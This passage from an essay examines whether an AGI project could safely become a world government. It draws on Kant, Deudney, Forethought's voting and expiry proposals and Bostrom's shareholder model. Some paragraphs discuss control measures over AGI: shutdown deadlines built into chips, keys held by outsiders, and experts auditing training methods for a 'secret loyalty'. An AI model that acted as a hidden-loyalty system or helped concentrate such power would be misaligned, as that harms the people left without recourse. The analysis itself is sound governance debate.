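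Philosophers debated whether one government could safely rule the world long before anyone imagined AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) begins its history with Dante, who wanted a universal monarch. He thought a ruler who possessed everything would have nothing left to covet. He also argued that two equal rulers who quarrel need a judge with authority over both, which the US and China would lack if they governed jointly.

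Immanuel Kant feared that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse, because laws lose their force as a government extends its reach. AGI would make the collapse less likely but the despotism worse, since a government could put a capable and obedient official in every village.

Scholars disagree about what kind of world state Kant opposed. According to Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only one created by violence. If so, his objection would not apply to a negotiated merger. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence but judged them by how they governed. On Fang's reading, even a world state that formed voluntarily and had a republican constitution would be in greater danger of despotism than a single country.

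Fang gives two reasons for this. People take part in public debate when it bears on their own lives, and most would find decisions made for the whole planet too remote to bother with. A world state would also have no competitors. Kant wrote that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". He reasoned that a state needs wealth to be strong and that people need some freedom to create wealth, so a ruler who fears his neighbours has to leave his people partly free.

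A government whose AGIs designed and built everything could grow rich without giving its people freedom, so fear of its neighbours would no longer give it a reason to leave them free. This weakens Kant's case for keeping states separate, because several states with AGI might all be as despotic as a single world state. Separate states would still offer some hope of escape. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to world government partly because people could not leave it. A coalition that controlled only AGI would preserve much of the freedom to leave, but nobody could escape its surveillance of computers by emigrating.

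Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, is more optimistic. He thinks a world state is inevitable, partly because destructive weapons are spreading to weaker countries and groups, which can then use the threat of harm to win recognition and demand that great powers submit to common laws. A coalition that kept AGI to itself might take away their power to do harm before they had won that recognition.

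In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an alternative to both unrestrained states and a single ruler, a structure between the two that he calls negarchy. His example is the American union from 1787 to 1861. The union was not fully a state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate force, but its members were not fully independent either. They had their own militias, while the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. Deudney values such a union because it guards against despotism at home as well as war between its members.

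The American states restrained each other and their common government fairly well for seventy years. They also agreed to return people who escaped from slavery. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved and had no vote. Southern states had joined partly because the Constitution protected slaveholders, so the arrangement that protected the states from one another also helped keep those people enslaved.

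Deudney's *Bounding Power* extends the idea to the whole world and argues that political liberty cannot survive without new global unions. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts this view with a "Weberian" school, which holds that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war. For AGI, Deudney's approach looks safer, because nobody would hold all the power. But as a review from the Carnegie Council points out, people have to build political restraints where mountains or a lack of advanced weapons do not already provide them. AGI would overcome most natural barriers, so the founders of a coalition would have to build restraints on themselves, including some that outsiders could operate.

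### Governments, votes and expiry dates

In January 2026 Forethought suggested terms for an AGI project that might become a world government. It holds these views weakly, and argues only that this possibility makes such terms more attractive.

Governments would run the project, because companies' rules were not designed to govern the use of political power. Even if a company's board controlled its chief executive, the largest shareholders would rule, and they are a tiny part of society. Voters can dismiss a democratic government only if officials count the votes and soldiers accept the result, and a president with obedient AGIs would not need those officials or soldiers. In a condominium, a Chinese government that voters cannot dismiss would hold half the command.

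Forethought also wants several governments in charge, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But its plan for an allied project would let the United States decide ordinary matters alone.

The members would all be democracies. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did. A global electorate might therefore be more willing to accept a dictator than the members' own voters would be. Still, nearly a third of the public held this view in the countries that are supposed to be safe, and support for democracy there could fall after they joined.

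Forethought also argues that excluding the rest of the world would sacrifice little moral diversity. Moving from one dictator to a hundred million people multiplies the number of people in control by 100 million, while moving from a large democratic coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. Excluding the rest may indeed lose little variety of opinion, but people also need representation to stop others from taking what they have. Billions of people outside the coalition would have no vote, and its members could all gain at their expense.

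Each country's number of votes would be set in advance. If it depended on population, a country could create digital citizens and outvote everyone else. Suppose two countries each have 50 votes and 100 million people, and one doubles its population every year while the other's stays the same. After ten years it would have 1,024 times as many people as the other. Under one person, one vote, it would control 99.9% of the votes, rather than the half it would keep with a set number.

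If two countries had equal votes in the coalition and one had a thousand times as many people, each of its citizens would have about a thousandth of the influence of a citizen of the other. Forethought acknowledges this problem but does not solve it. Britain once had a milder version. Until 1832, the nearly deserted borough of Old Sarum elected two members of parliament, and Parliament abolished such seats only after riots and a long political crisis. If those with the extra votes commanded an AGI, riots would probably not persuade them to give those votes up.

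Forethought would also weight the votes, because otherwise each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighting would make the project more acceptable to Washington, but it would leave small countries with little more influence than the elected members of the Security Council have. Neither rule would give a vote to anyone outside the coalition.

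The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, when AGI could help design something better. But someone would have to make the members leave. Livy tells how Rome gave ten men full power for a year to write down its laws, and how their successors refused to step down when their term ended in 449 BC. They resigned after the army and the common people marched out of the city in protest, which would put little pressure on rulers with AGI soldiers.

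The founders of the UN also promised a review. Smaller countries disliked the veto, so the Charter put a conference to revise its terms on the agenda for the General Assembly's tenth annual session. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference at an "appropriate time", but the conference has never met. Even if it did meet, its proposals would need the approval of all five permanent members.

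The members' bargaining power depends largely on what happens if the talks fail. If the old rules continue, members who like them can refuse every proposal. If the AGI shuts down instead, everyone has a reason to settle, but any member can demand large concessions before signing. Engineers could build the shutdown deadline into the chips, as Plan A does with its "continue" messages, and give some of the keys to countries outside the coalition. Those countries would then have power over the coalition until its members could replace the chips.

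### Promises to everyone else

Forethought also proposes giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. It doesn't explain how a project that could disarm everyone would make those reassurances credible.

Ukraine's experience is not encouraging. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, and to ask the UN Security Council to help it if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and vetoed a Security Council resolution rejecting the referendum it used to justify the seizure.

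Benefits are easier to secure if outsiders receive things that nobody can take back. A published drug formula remains useful whatever the coalition does next, whereas the coalition could cut off internet access to an AGI at any time. Outsiders should therefore ask for factories, chips and open knowledge rather than subscriptions. They would have to ask while the coalition still feared theft or sabotage.

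### Shareholders and readers

Bostrom's open global investment model would rely on property law instead of new treaties. The host government would promise not to seize the leading AGI company, and influential shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence.

Bostrom argues that an investor-owned company would also be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide probably has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States owned AGI alone and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 96% of the world's people would have no stake. Ownership through the company would be slightly less unequal, though many of the poorest people would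 have no stake under either model.

Votes might be distributed much less equally than profits. Bostrom gives an example in which some shares carry one vote each, others ten, and founders' shares a thousand. If founders held 1% of the shares and the public held the rest at one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute votes widely too, but existing law would not require it.

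Shareholders would depend on the host government's own courts to protect them from that government. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up. Russia refused, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize its property abroad. Bostrom would spread data centres over several countries, which would give foreign courts something to seize. The threat of seizure might deter a government that still needed those computers. It would be less effective against a controlling coalition, since the governments hosting the data centres might be members of it. Shareholders also might not complain if the coalition mistreated other people but kept paying dividends.

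Research transparency, as in Plan A, would give people outside both governments a better chance to notice trouble. Foreign experts could search the published training methods for signs of a secret loyalty or an unsafe shortcut. But they would not see the orders governments gave the finished AGI. A coalition could keep a permanent record of those orders and release it after a delay, but an order to spy on an opposition party might do its damage long before the release.

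Publication also works only if its audience has some power. In Fang's account of Kant, a ruler listens to critics because the general public might turn against him. A few experts alarmed by a technical paper cannot put that kind of pressure on a government by themselves. Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes even between its members, and outsiders would have less standing to object than members would.

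Rival members would probably make each other keep publishing while they distrusted one another. If they came to trust each other, they might agree to stop, and nobody outside could make them resume. Stopping would at least be a warning to other countries, which could respond by withholding chip equipment or cutting the power to data centres on their territory, if the coalition still depended on either.
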